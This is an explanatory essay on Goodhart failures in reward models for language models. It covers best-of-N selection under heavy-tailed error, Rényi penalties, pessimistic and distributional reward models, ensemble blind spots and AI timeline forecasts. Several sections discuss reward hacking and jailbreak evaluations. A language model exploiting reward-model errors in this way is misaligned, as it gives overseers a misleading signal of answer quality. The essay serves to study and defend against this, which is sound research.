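The theory's least realistic assumption is that error in the reward is independent of true quality. An answer written to persuade a grader may score highly because it is misleading, in which case the same trait lowers its quality and raises the error in its score. A model of optimisation that assumes independence leaves out this kind of failure.

Kwa and colleagues concede that real reward models seem to violate independence, and they show that a natural way to relax it doesn't work. Suppose V is a standard Gaussian. Answers with V between −1 and 1 have a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers have no error. The error is light-tailed and averages 0 at every level of quality. However, a total above 6 is more than a million times as likely to come from an ordinary answer with a large error as from an answer whose value really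 exceeds 6. However high the threshold, the average value of the selected answers therefore stays limited. (The paper puts the limit at 0, but it is 1, because among ordinary answers the better ones are still likelier to reach a high total.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error has a mean of 0 and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is lowest. As selection becomes stricter, the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit. Someone who checked only the error's mean and variance at each level would not detect the problem.

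In a later paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to be correlated Gaussians. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then for each unit by which selection raises the proxy, the goal rises by

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 4 and b = 1, the formula gives 0.8 if the goal and the error are uncorrelated, 0.71 if c is 1, and 1 if c is −1. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence doesn't change the basic result for light tails, but they assume that the goal varies more than the error. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −0.25, so the goal falls as the proxy rises, even though nothing in the example has a heavy tail.

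In another heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low values of the goal. Selection then drives the goal down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. Raising the threshold tenfold reduces the average goal by a factor of 100 if the error's tail exponent is 2, and by a factor of 1,000 if it is 3. This reverses the usual warning about heavy tails and suggests that which answers are in the tail may matter more than how heavy it is, although the example relies on one specially constructed distribution.

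### Choosing the best of N answers

The effect of dependence is easiest to follow in best-of-N, where nobody retrains the model. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, start from the fact that best-of-N uses only the ranking of the scores. Let u be an answer's score quantile, so that an answer at 0.99 outscores 99% of the model's answers to the same prompt, and let v(u) be the average true value at that quantile. The expected value of the chosen answer is

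∫ v(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor N · u^(N−1) is the density of the highest of N random quantiles, and it concentrates near u = 1 as N grows. With 64 answers, the highest-scoring one comes from the top 1% of the reward distribution nearly half the time, so a reward model could rank the other 99% of answers perfectly and still lead to a bad choice.

An extra answer changes the outcome only if it scores higher than the best so far, so the benefit of another answer depends on whether v(u) is rising or falling near the quantile 1 − 1/N. Gui and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the value of best-of-N can't change direction more often than v(u) does. If v(u) never falls, more answers never hurt on average. If v(u) rises to a single peak and then falls, developers can safely stop at the first N where another answer no longer helps.

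The shape of v(u) depends on the error. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, with value 1, and half are wrong, with value 0. A correct answer then scores 10 if its error is 9, and a wrong answer if its error is 10, so the probability that an answer scoring 10 is correct depends on how much likelier the first case is than the second. The table gives the probability that an answer with a given score is correct. In the first three columns of probabilities, the error has variance 1 and is independent of correctness. In the last, the error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 for wrong answers and 0.5 for correct ones.

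| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian, larger errors for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% | 67% |
| 3 | 92% | 80% | 80% | 6% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 80% | 70% | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 80% | 60% | Practically 0 |

With Gaussian error, each extra unit of error reduces the likelihood by a larger factor than the last, so an answer with a very high score is almost certainly correct. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails, so each extra unit reduces the likelihood by the same factor, and the probability that the answer is correct levels off as the score rises. With Student-t error, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. A very high score is then almost no evidence that the answer is correct, and the probability returns to the 50% that a random choice would give.

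Gui and colleagues prove these three results for any bounded true value and independent error. They also prove that if the error is Gaussian but its variance depends on the true value, the best-of-N choice settles on the true value with the largest variance as N grows. If that value is below average, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random once N is large enough.

They checked the theory with simulated scores and values of N up to 512. Gaussian error never produced a decline, and Laplace error produced none beyond random fluctuations. Student-t error with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom produced a decline at every level of correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, the value was still rising at N = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. When the variance was larger for bad answers, the results declined in four of six simulations, in the worst case to below random choice.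 In one of those four, the reward still ranked pairs of answers correctly 83% of the time. The researchers chose the error distributions themselves, as Kwa and colleagues did in their simulation.

The case with 30 degrees of freedom shows why a small test can't rule out a later decline. If two reward models differ only in how they rank the top 0.01% of answers, their best-of-32 results can differ by at most 0.32% of the range of true values, but their best-of-10,000 results can differ by up to 63%. Gui and colleagues therefore advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of answers they have tested.

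### Failures in real answer pools

Gui and colleagues also used public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models on five kinds of task. Thirteen reward models scored the answers. Because every answer could be checked, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring with the share among all answers. The top four were correct less often than average in 6 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, all involving MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems.

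One reward model did best with N = 2, and by N = 32 accuracy had dropped 5.9 percentage points. Three others made results worse as soon as N exceeded 1, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points by N = 32. The one with the 7.6-point loss had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the problem. Another was a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one whose scores had looked roughly Gaussian to Kwa and colleagues. Light-tailed scores evidently do not rule out poor selection among the highest-scoring answers.

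In a separate test with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer. When given only the answer, one did, with results that peaked at N = 4 and were 6 points lower at N = 256. But this decline largely disappeared when the researchers masked the question and kept the usual chat format, so the changed format may have caused it.

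To test a remedy, they split the prompts for each combination into two halves. If the top four answers in one half were worse than average, they capped N at the value that worked best there and measured the effect on the other half. They then swapped the halves and repeated the test. The cap clearly helped in only 9 of 130 tests, eight on the programming problems and one on a set of science questions. In the six combinations with bad top answers, capping N raised accuracy by 9.2 points on average compared with always using 32 answers. Across all 65 combinations, the gain was 0.85 points.

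Checking the top answers predicted where a cap would help. In about 98% of comparisons between a test where the cap helped and one where it didn't, this check assigned the higher risk to the test where it helped. Ordinary ranking accuracy did almost as well, at 97%, and nine positive cases are too few to show which predicts better. The spread of the highest scores, without information about correctness, was no use as a predictor. The cap was not clearly better than soft best-of-N, a simpler remedy that picks an answer at random but favours those with higher scores. Soft best-of-N gained 9.2 points in the same six combinations.

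### Bounded rewards

Capping the reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. In the Pareto example, if every reward above 100 counts as 100, giving outcomes above 10,000 a probability of 0.001 raises the mean reward by about 0.1 instead of 20. Researchers who train agents on Atari video games have long clipped each change in score to between −1 and 1.

A drawback of limiting the reward is that large differences stop mattering. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If developers clip its profits and losses, it has no more reason to avoid a ruinous loss than a bad one. The limit also has to apply to the reward for each answer. If developers instead limit the average reward and keep the KL penalty, the best policy reaches a high average through a rare exploit and leaves everything else unchanged.

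Rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer best-of-N selects if it keeps their order. Clipping changes the choice only by creating ties at the limit.

### Replacing the KL penalty

A different penalty can make rare exploits expensive. Zhang and colleagues propose the Rényi divergence, which for an order q above 1 is

ln(Σ P(x)^q / Q(x)^(q−1)) / (q − 1)

where P is the new distribution and Q the original one. It approaches the KL divergence as q approaches 1. With q = 2, the penalty depends on the square of each new probability divided by the old one. Raising the Pareto probability above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 then costs ln(0.001²/0.00000001 + 0.998), or 4.6 nats, instead of 0.0105. For thresholds of 1 million and 100 million, with the new probabilities in the table above, the cost rises to 9.2 and 13.8 nats, whereas the KL cost falls.

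The two penalties also lead to different optimal models. With a KL penalty, the optimal model weights each answer by an exponential function of its reward. With a Rényi penalty of order 2, the weight is 0 up to a threshold and then rises linearly with the reward, so an extreme reward has much less influence.

Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the rise in the proxy reward, provided the reward is sub-Weibull. That condition allows some heavy tails but not power laws. For a Pareto reward with exponent 1.5 and a mean of 3, raising the probability of exceeding 100 million from one in a trillion to one in 10 million produces an order-2 divergence of only 0.01 nats but raises the mean by 30. At a threshold of a trillion, the same divergence allows a rise of 300. Limiting the divergence at a higher order, such as 4, would prevent this, but a developer would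 have to know roughly how heavy the tail was to choose the order. The theorem also limits only the proxy reward, so it doesn't guarantee any gain in true value.

For their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the scores of a small reward model, and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. They made the training scores heavy-tailed by raising them to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. With a KL penalty, the scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as training continued. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, they usually rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when the researchers instead added heavy-tailed noise to the training scores.

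The comparison gave both penalties the same weight. For any given change in the model, the Rényi divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty. The Rényi penalty also did better in another experiment, where heavy tails arose from exploitation of a reward model's weaknesses instead of from an artificial transformation. Both experiments were scored by another reward model instead of by people, and it could share some errors with the reward model used in training.

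Best-of-N has some protection of this kind, since it can't make any answer more than N times as likely as before. The highest score also grows slowly with N, by the bound on sub-Weibull maxima. But the chosen answers can still be bad when the proxy score grows slowly, as the failures on programming problems show.

### Adapting to the scores for each prompt

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, propose a selection rule that becomes more cautious when the scores for a prompt have a heavy tail, by which they mean that many answers score close to the maximum. No tail can be heavy in the usual sense, because they scale scores to lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the probability of scoring within d of the maximum is about d^(1/κ). About 32% of answers score above 0.9 when κ = 2, which counts as a heavy tail, but only 0.01% do when κ = 0.25, a light one.

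The method estimates κ for each prompt by applying the Hill estimator to the distances from the maximum. If κ is small, it weights answers by e^(r/λ), where r is the score and λ sets how strongly the rule favours high scores. If κ is large, it moves towards the more cautious weight 1 + r/λ. With λ = 0.1, an answer scoring 1 is about 148 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0.5 under the exponential rule, but only 1.8 times as likely under the cautious rule. The argument for switching is that a cautious rule rarely selects excellent scores when they are rare, while favouring them strongly when they are common adds little benefit and risks selecting errors.

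Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with known answers, using three language models, four reward models and up to 1,024 answers per prompt. They didn't add any artificial error. Ordinary best-of-N typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. The cautious rule avoided the decline but stopped improving early. The adaptive rule also avoided it and reached higher accuracy than the cautious rule. A test on general instructions gave a similar result, although its "true" scores came from another reward model.

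These declines on mathematics contrast with Gui and colleagues' results, where almost all the failures were in programming. The larger N may explain part of the difference, but Gui and colleagues found no clear decline on mathematics even with 256 answers when the reward models were given the question as well as the answer. They also used different reward models, and their results suggest that the risk depends on the combination of language model, reward model and task.

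Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate of κ can be very noisy with fewer than 50 answers, and that scores with several peaks can distort it. The formula that turns κ into a degree of caution is a rule of thumb. Because κ depends only on the scores, the method would treat a set in which 30% of answers score above 0.9 the same way whether those answers were all correct or all shared a mistake that the reward model does not detect. Gui and colleagues' check can distinguish these cases, but only for tasks where someone can establish which answers are correct.

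## What is lost when reward uncertainty becomes a mean and a variance?

A mean and a variance don't show whether an outlying score is high or low. They can also hide that the scores fall into two groups because people want different things. Training methods that use only these two numbers can still reduce risk, but like methods that use more information, they fail when every reward model makes the same mistake.

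### How to represent an uncertain reward

A reward can be uncertain because the training data are limited or because people disagree about the answer. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) gives an example of the effect of limited data. Ten reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. More data would reduce this variation, but it wouldn't make people agree.

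Researchers commonly represent the uncertainty in one of these ways:

- An ensemble uses the spread of several reward models' scores. Cheaper versions share one language model and train several small networks on top of it, or use dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network on each run.
- A Laplace approximation, usually applied only to the last layer of the network, gives a Gaussian distribution for the reward.
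- A mean-and-variance model predicts both numbers directly for each answer.
- Quantile regression predicts a series of quantiles, such as the 5%, 10% and 15% quantiles, and doesn't assume a particular shape.

Ensembles and Laplace approximations mainly measure the effect of limited data. Models that predict a variance or quantiles mainly measure disagreement.

The spread of an ensemble's scores can be meaningless because comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so each member can add its own constant to every score. If one member scores two answers 1 and 3 and another scores them 11 and 13, both prefer the second answer by 2 points, but their scores for each answer differ by 10. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small training penalty that keeps the scores of each pair centred on zero.

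*RewardUQ* compares dropout, a Laplace approximation and two kinds of ensemble, using language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Its symmetric bounds on the rewards also give bounds on people's preferences. For example, if two answers score 3 and 1, each plus or minus 0.5, their scores differ by 1 to 3 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people then prefer the higher-scoring answer between 73% and 95% of the time.

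The comparison rewards methods for being confident when right and penalises them for being confident when wrong. The Laplace approximation scored highest in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method, and starting from a model already tuned to score answers helped considerably. All four methods use symmetric bounds, so the results don't show whether asymmetric bounds would be better. The study also didn't use the reward models to train a language model.

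### The pessimistic reward

If a reward is uncertain, developers can lower it before training a language model on it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for how much to lower it. Let p be the distribution of the reward r for one answer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q that makes the answer look worse, but pays a price for moving away from p. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

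E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖p)

where E_Q is the average under Q. To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define a new distribution

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z

which moves probability towards low rewards. Substituting p(r) = Q\*(r) · Z · exp(r/β) into the KL divergence turns the adversary's total into

β · KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log Z

The first term is never negative, and it is zero when Q equals Q\*. The minimum is therefore the pessimistic reward:

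−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For a very large β, the adversary can hardly change anything, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches 0, it gives the lowest possible reward. (A related Bayesian argument gives the same formula with both minus signs removed, which raises uncertain rewards instead of lowering them. Developers who want to prevent the exploitation of errors need the pessimistic version.)

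The logarithm can be expanded in cumulants, which are summary numbers closely related to moments. The first two are the mean μ and the variance σ². The third, κ₃, is negative when the outlying values are low, and the fourth, κ₄, is the excess kurtosis times σ⁴. The expansion is

μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − κ₄/(24β³) + …

For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero, so the pessimistic reward is exactly μ − σ²/(2β). Developers already subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean as a rule of thumb, choosing the multiple by trial and error. Hahami and colleagues instead set the multiple using the β of the KL penalty in RLHF, though they accept that the two values of β don't have to be equal.

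Suppose eight members of a ten-member ensemble score an answer 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At β = 1, the Gaussian formula gives too high a value because it doesn't account for the outlying scores being low. At β = 0.25, it gives a value that is far too low, below every member's score. (Dividing by 9 instead of 10 in the variance, as Hahami and colleagues do, gives −0.22 and −4.49 for these two cases.) Including more terms of the expansion doesn't necessarily help. At β = 1, adding the third and fourth terms gives −1.17, further from the exact value than the Gaussian result. For this ensemble, the series converges only if β is above about 1.16.

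The next table compares this ensemble with another that has the same mean and variance but two unusually high scores. The last column shows the expected shortfall, here the average of the lowest 20% of scores.

| Scores | Gaussian formula, β = 1 | Exact, β = 1 | Expected shortfall, lowest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of 2, two of −2 | −0.08 | −0.46 | −2 |
| Eight of 0.4, two of 4.4 | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.4 |

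The Gaussian formula scores the two answers equally, although two members rate the first one as bad and none rates the second one as bad.

### Why the Gaussian formula may still be the better choice

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the Gaussian formula for ensembles of the usual three to ten members. With so few scores, even the variance is hard to estimate. For K members, its typical error is about √(2/(K − 1)) of its true value, or 71% for five members and 47% for ten. Higher cumulants are even harder to estimate. Applying the exact formula to a small sample gives a result that is too high on average, and when β is small, a single low score can dominate the result.

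This argument concerns estimation error, so it weakens as ensembles grow. A small ensemble may also miss the second peak. If one in five reward models trained this way would score an answer −2, an ensemble of five has a 33% chance of containing none of them. All five then give the answer a score of 2, so every formula returns 2.

If the distribution has a heavy lower tail, the average of exp(−r/β) is infinite and the exact formula can't be used. Hahami and colleagues suggest expected shortfall for such cases. Their paper is theoretical, and they infer from the success of variance penalties in earlier work that real ensembles are probably fairly symmetric with a single peak.

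Experiments by Banerjee and colleagues support the use of the variance. They strengthened the penalty for moving away from the original language model wherever the reward had a large variance. In one experiment, they trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with this method and 80 with an ordinary penalty, using an ensemble of ten reward models. They then scored the results with a larger reward model. With the ordinary penalty, 29% of the trained models scored worse than the original, compared with 5% with the new method. The average scores were about the same. Part of the difference may arise because the published algorithm doesn't equalise the overall strength of the two penalties.

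The exact formula for combining reward models' scores seems to matter little. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus one standard deviation. The differences were generally small, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

### Planning for lava

Choosing an action by its worst result over a sample of possible reward functions goes back at least to *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. The engineer tests it on maps of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava, which the engineer never considered.

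The robot treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. It assumes that engineers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the training maps. If w is the intended reward and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · true value of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training)

Here β measures how well the engineer writes rewards. The robot applies Bayes' rule to get a distribution over w. Since the training maps contain no lava, a reward that penalises lava explains the evidence as well as one that doesn't, so the value of lava stays uncertain.

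Suppose the robot's sample contains three equally likely values for crossing lava, −10, 0 and 10, and the shorter route is worth another 3 points. The average value of crossing lava is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward takes the shortcut. Maximising the expected reward over many reward functions is always the same as maximising their mean, which discards the uncertainty. A robot that plans for the worst case values the shortcut at −7 and goes around.

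Bayes' rule requires summing over every reward the engineer could have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other sums over possible routes, which treats the written reward as a set of demonstrations of good behaviour. The researchers also had to choose a common zero for the sampled rewards, because adding different constants to them can change the worst case, just as it can change the spread of an ensemble.

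The test maps were 5% lava, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered it. They plot these shares without giving exact numbers, but report that their approach did substantially better than taking the written reward literally. It worked reliably when the robot had a separate indicator for each type of ground. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers describing each square and had no lava indicator. The approach still helped, but all the methods did much worse if a classifier first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

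Worst-case planning can also make the robot too cautious. If the possible values for lava are −10, 0 and 10, the unfamiliar ground could equally well be valuable, but the robot would still avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the engineer will often be better.

### When people disagree

Averaging can also hide a second peak that comes from differences between people rather than from limited data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. One example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and could mention the Pell Grant, US government aid for students from low-income families.

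Suppose a chatbot can include information that is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to everyone else. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of users prefer an answer without it. If these are the only two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model scores the answer without the information higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The gap would be the same if the information were worth 1,000 points to low-income users, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone prefers an answer.

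When people value the same answers differently, even the mean can be wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their average probability of beating another answer, which is the voting rule called the Borda count. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. The two rankings usually match if the variation between people is the same for every answer. The Borda count also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which can be an advantage because following the people with the strongest feelings could be dangerous.

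Their remedy is to predict a distribution of rewards for each answer. One version predicts a Gaussian. Another, called categorical, assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so the distribution can have more than one peak. They trained both on a dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, without labeling which criterion applied to each pair. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, and measured how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one.

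| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer, using one score or the mean | Prefers the harmful answer, using the 1% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | Not available |
| Gaussian | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 13.4% |

Jailbreak answers tend to score well for helpfulness and badly for harmlessness, so a low quantile penalises them. Using the quantile reduced the Gaussian model's accuracy at judging helpfulness from 68.4% to 66.4% and left the categorical model's at 66.2%. This is fairly direct evidence that the shape of the distribution matters. However, the paper gives no error bars for these rates, and it tested only the reward models' choices, not a chatbot trained on those models. The Gaussian model was still useful for detecting disagreement between the two kinds of judgement. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variance when it was trained on the combined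 data, compared with 77% and 89% when it was trained on one kind of judgement at a time.

The categorical model may not find the real peaks, because pairwise comparisons may not contain enough information. Suppose half the users rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50, as it would if everyone chose at random. Full rankings distinguish the two cases, because the divided users produce only two of the six possible orders.

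Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, had already used rankings to solve this problem for robots. In their example, a robot has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf, where fruit normally goes, is full. The top shelf holds cooked meals and the bottom shelf holds toys. If half the users want the banana on the top shelf and half want it on the bottom, a robot that averages the two heights will choose the middle shelf and may knock other fruit off.

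Their method learns several reward functions and the share of users who hold each one, and it chooses the questions that should be most informative. Drawing on earlier theory, they show that rankings of K items are enough to identify up to ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋! reward functions, apart from exceptional cases. Rankings of six items are therefore enough for two groups of users, and rankings of eight items for six groups. In tests with a simulated lunar lander and a real robot arm, the method needed less data than the alternatives. But it assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is a much stronger assumption for a chatbot's answers than for a robot's movements.

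### Quantile reward models

*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) later used ratings instead of relying only on comparisons. Its model predicts 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95%, for each of 19 attributes such as helpfulness and safety. For the 5% quantile, the training loss adds 0.95 for each point by which a prediction is too high and 0.05 for each point by which it is too low. The total loss is smallest when 5% of the ratings lie below the prediction.

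A second network then gives each attribute a weight and averages the attributes' quantiles. This step can remove the peaks that the method is meant to preserve. Suppose an answer's helpfulness is almost certainly 1 and its safety almost certainly 0, and the weights are equal. A mixture of the two distributions would have peaks at 0 and 1, but averaging their quantiles gives a single peak at 0.5. The averaging may therefore hide a conflict between attributes, although two peaks within one attribute can survive.

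On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Dorka's model scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for a similar model that predicts one number per attribute. Dorka also trained two chatbots, one on the mean reward and one on the average of −exp(−λr), which penalises low rewards most. This average ranks reward distributions in the same order as the pessimistic reward with β = 1/λ. The second chatbot's answers had higher reward quantiles from 5% to 25% and about the same mean reward. Dorka used the same reward model to train the chatbots and to score their answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people would find fewer of the second chatbot's answers bad. The lowest quantile the model predicts is 5%, so it gives no specific estimate for a reaction that only one person in 1,000 would have.

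### When every member is wrong

An ensemble's spread measures only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose five reward models share an error with a standard deviation of 2, and each also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error of their average has a standard deviation of about 2.01, but their scores typically differ by only about 0.5. Adding members reduces only the independent part of the average's error.

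Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such shared errors by training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and turning each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when used to choose the best of 16 answers, two reward models built on different language models disagreed more than half the time. In a summarisation task, answers chosen by an ensemble built on different language models beat the original language model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on a single language model and 85.3% for a single reward model.

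Even the more varied ensembles shared some errors. After the researchers trained a chatbot on helpfulness scores, about 50% of its answers were written as lists, compared with about 8% in the original data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble members all scored these changes as improvements, so the errors did not show up in their spread. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for answers near the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same way.

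Banerjee and colleagues' theory excludes this problem by assuming that reward errors are centred on the true reward. Inverse reward design has a similar problem when the robot's set of possible rewards contains nothing close to the intended one, for example because the robot can describe the ground only by its colour values. The worst case over that set may then not reflect the real danger.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes recent designs that try to make reward models more varied by combining several specialised scoring networks, though these generally need more compute to run. Researchers can also check the results with a judge that has different training. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when the judge was a language model not trained on the preference data than when it was a large reward model trained on the same data as the ensemble.

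## How does the assumed distribution change forecasts of AI capability?

The assumed distribution can change the probability of very fast progress several-fold, even if the forecast has the right mean and variance. The effect is small for milestones a few months away and grows for later ones.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, METR used to estimate that this horizon doubled every 7 months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

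Suppose a forecaster gives the 7-month rate an 80% chance of holding for the next two years and the 3.6-month rate a 20% chance. Over two years, task length would double 3.4 times at the slower rate, growing 11-fold, or 6.7 times at the faster rate, growing 102-fold. The number of doublings has a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The table compares this forecast with a Gaussian for the number of doublings that has the same mean and variance.

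| Growth in two years | Two-trend forecast | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 8-fold | 0 | 20% |
| At least 50-fold | 20% | 11% |
| At least 90-fold | 20% | 3% |
| At least 200-fold | 0 | 0.3% |

The Gaussian underestimates the probability of 90-fold growth by a factor of more than six, and overestimates the probability of growth that neither trend allows. The first error is so large partly because 90-fold is just below the exact growth that the fast trend gives. If growth under each trend also varied with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the two-trend forecast would give 90-fold growth a probability of 13%, and the Gaussian would give it 4%.

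A single median doesn't show that growth could follow either of two trends. The Gaussian's median is 17-fold growth, which matches neither trend. The two-trend forecast's median is 11-fold, and would be the same whether the fast trend's probability were 1% or 49%. An 80% interval, from 11-fold to 102-fold, does include the fast trend, but only because that trend's probability is above 10%.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) describes making a similar mistake. Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one, and progress then followed the faster one.

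### What timeline models assume

A timeline model turns growth rates into dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one alongside *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. The model drew most of its inputs from lognormal distributions and used a mixture of growth shapes. In some simulated futures the doubling time stayed constant, and in others each doubling took less time than the one before (superexponential growth).

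The next table shows how much that shape matters. It starts from an 80% time horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time) of 3.1 hours, which METR measured in May 2026 for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The first doubling takes 4 months, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| 80% time horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
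|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 5.4 months | 5.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 1 working year | 25 months | 37 months | 57 months |
| 3 working years | 27 months | 44 months | 73 months |
| 100 working years | 33 months | 64 months | 143 months |

All three curves agree about the 8-hour horizon, so data on short tasks can hardly distinguish them. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A critic can fairly object that this curve builds an infinite horizon into its assumptions, though a defender can reply that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have no finite horizon.

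The forecasters have also changed their inputs. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Kokotajlo had cut the median doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the 80% horizon required for an "automated coder" from 3 years to 1. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if it meant losing all its human software engineers. In the table, the shorter horizon requirement alone brings the date forward by 2 to 16 months, depending on the curve.

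METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's current 33-parameter model for depending too much on time horizons. Changing one parameter, which controls whether growth is superexponential, could move the forecast for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project's forecasters Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely accept the criticism. They concede that perhaps no finite time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

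METR's alternative has eight parameters and does without time horizons. Software efficiency S grows at the rate

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

where L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half of them doubles the effective labour on each. A larger β means that further improvements become harder to find sooner. The share f follows an S-shaped curve in log(C · S), and a parameter v sets how steep it is. Raising f from 50% to 73% takes an e^(1/v)-fold increase in C · S, which is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold over the range that the model allows. The median date for automating 99% of AI research is 2032.

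The model draws its uncertain parameters from triangular distributions, which have one peak and fixed limits. According to METR's note, dates after 2036 require both slow automation and a high β. If the triangles peak in the middle of their ranges, 1/v exceeds 3.6 in 10% of runs and β exceeds 0.9 in 4%. The model draws them independently, so both happen in only 0.4% of runs. If the same difficulty caused both, the figure could be as high as 4%. Labour and computing power follow fixed paths, so no run contains a sudden collapse in chip supply or a deliberate pause.

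### A surprise in November 2026

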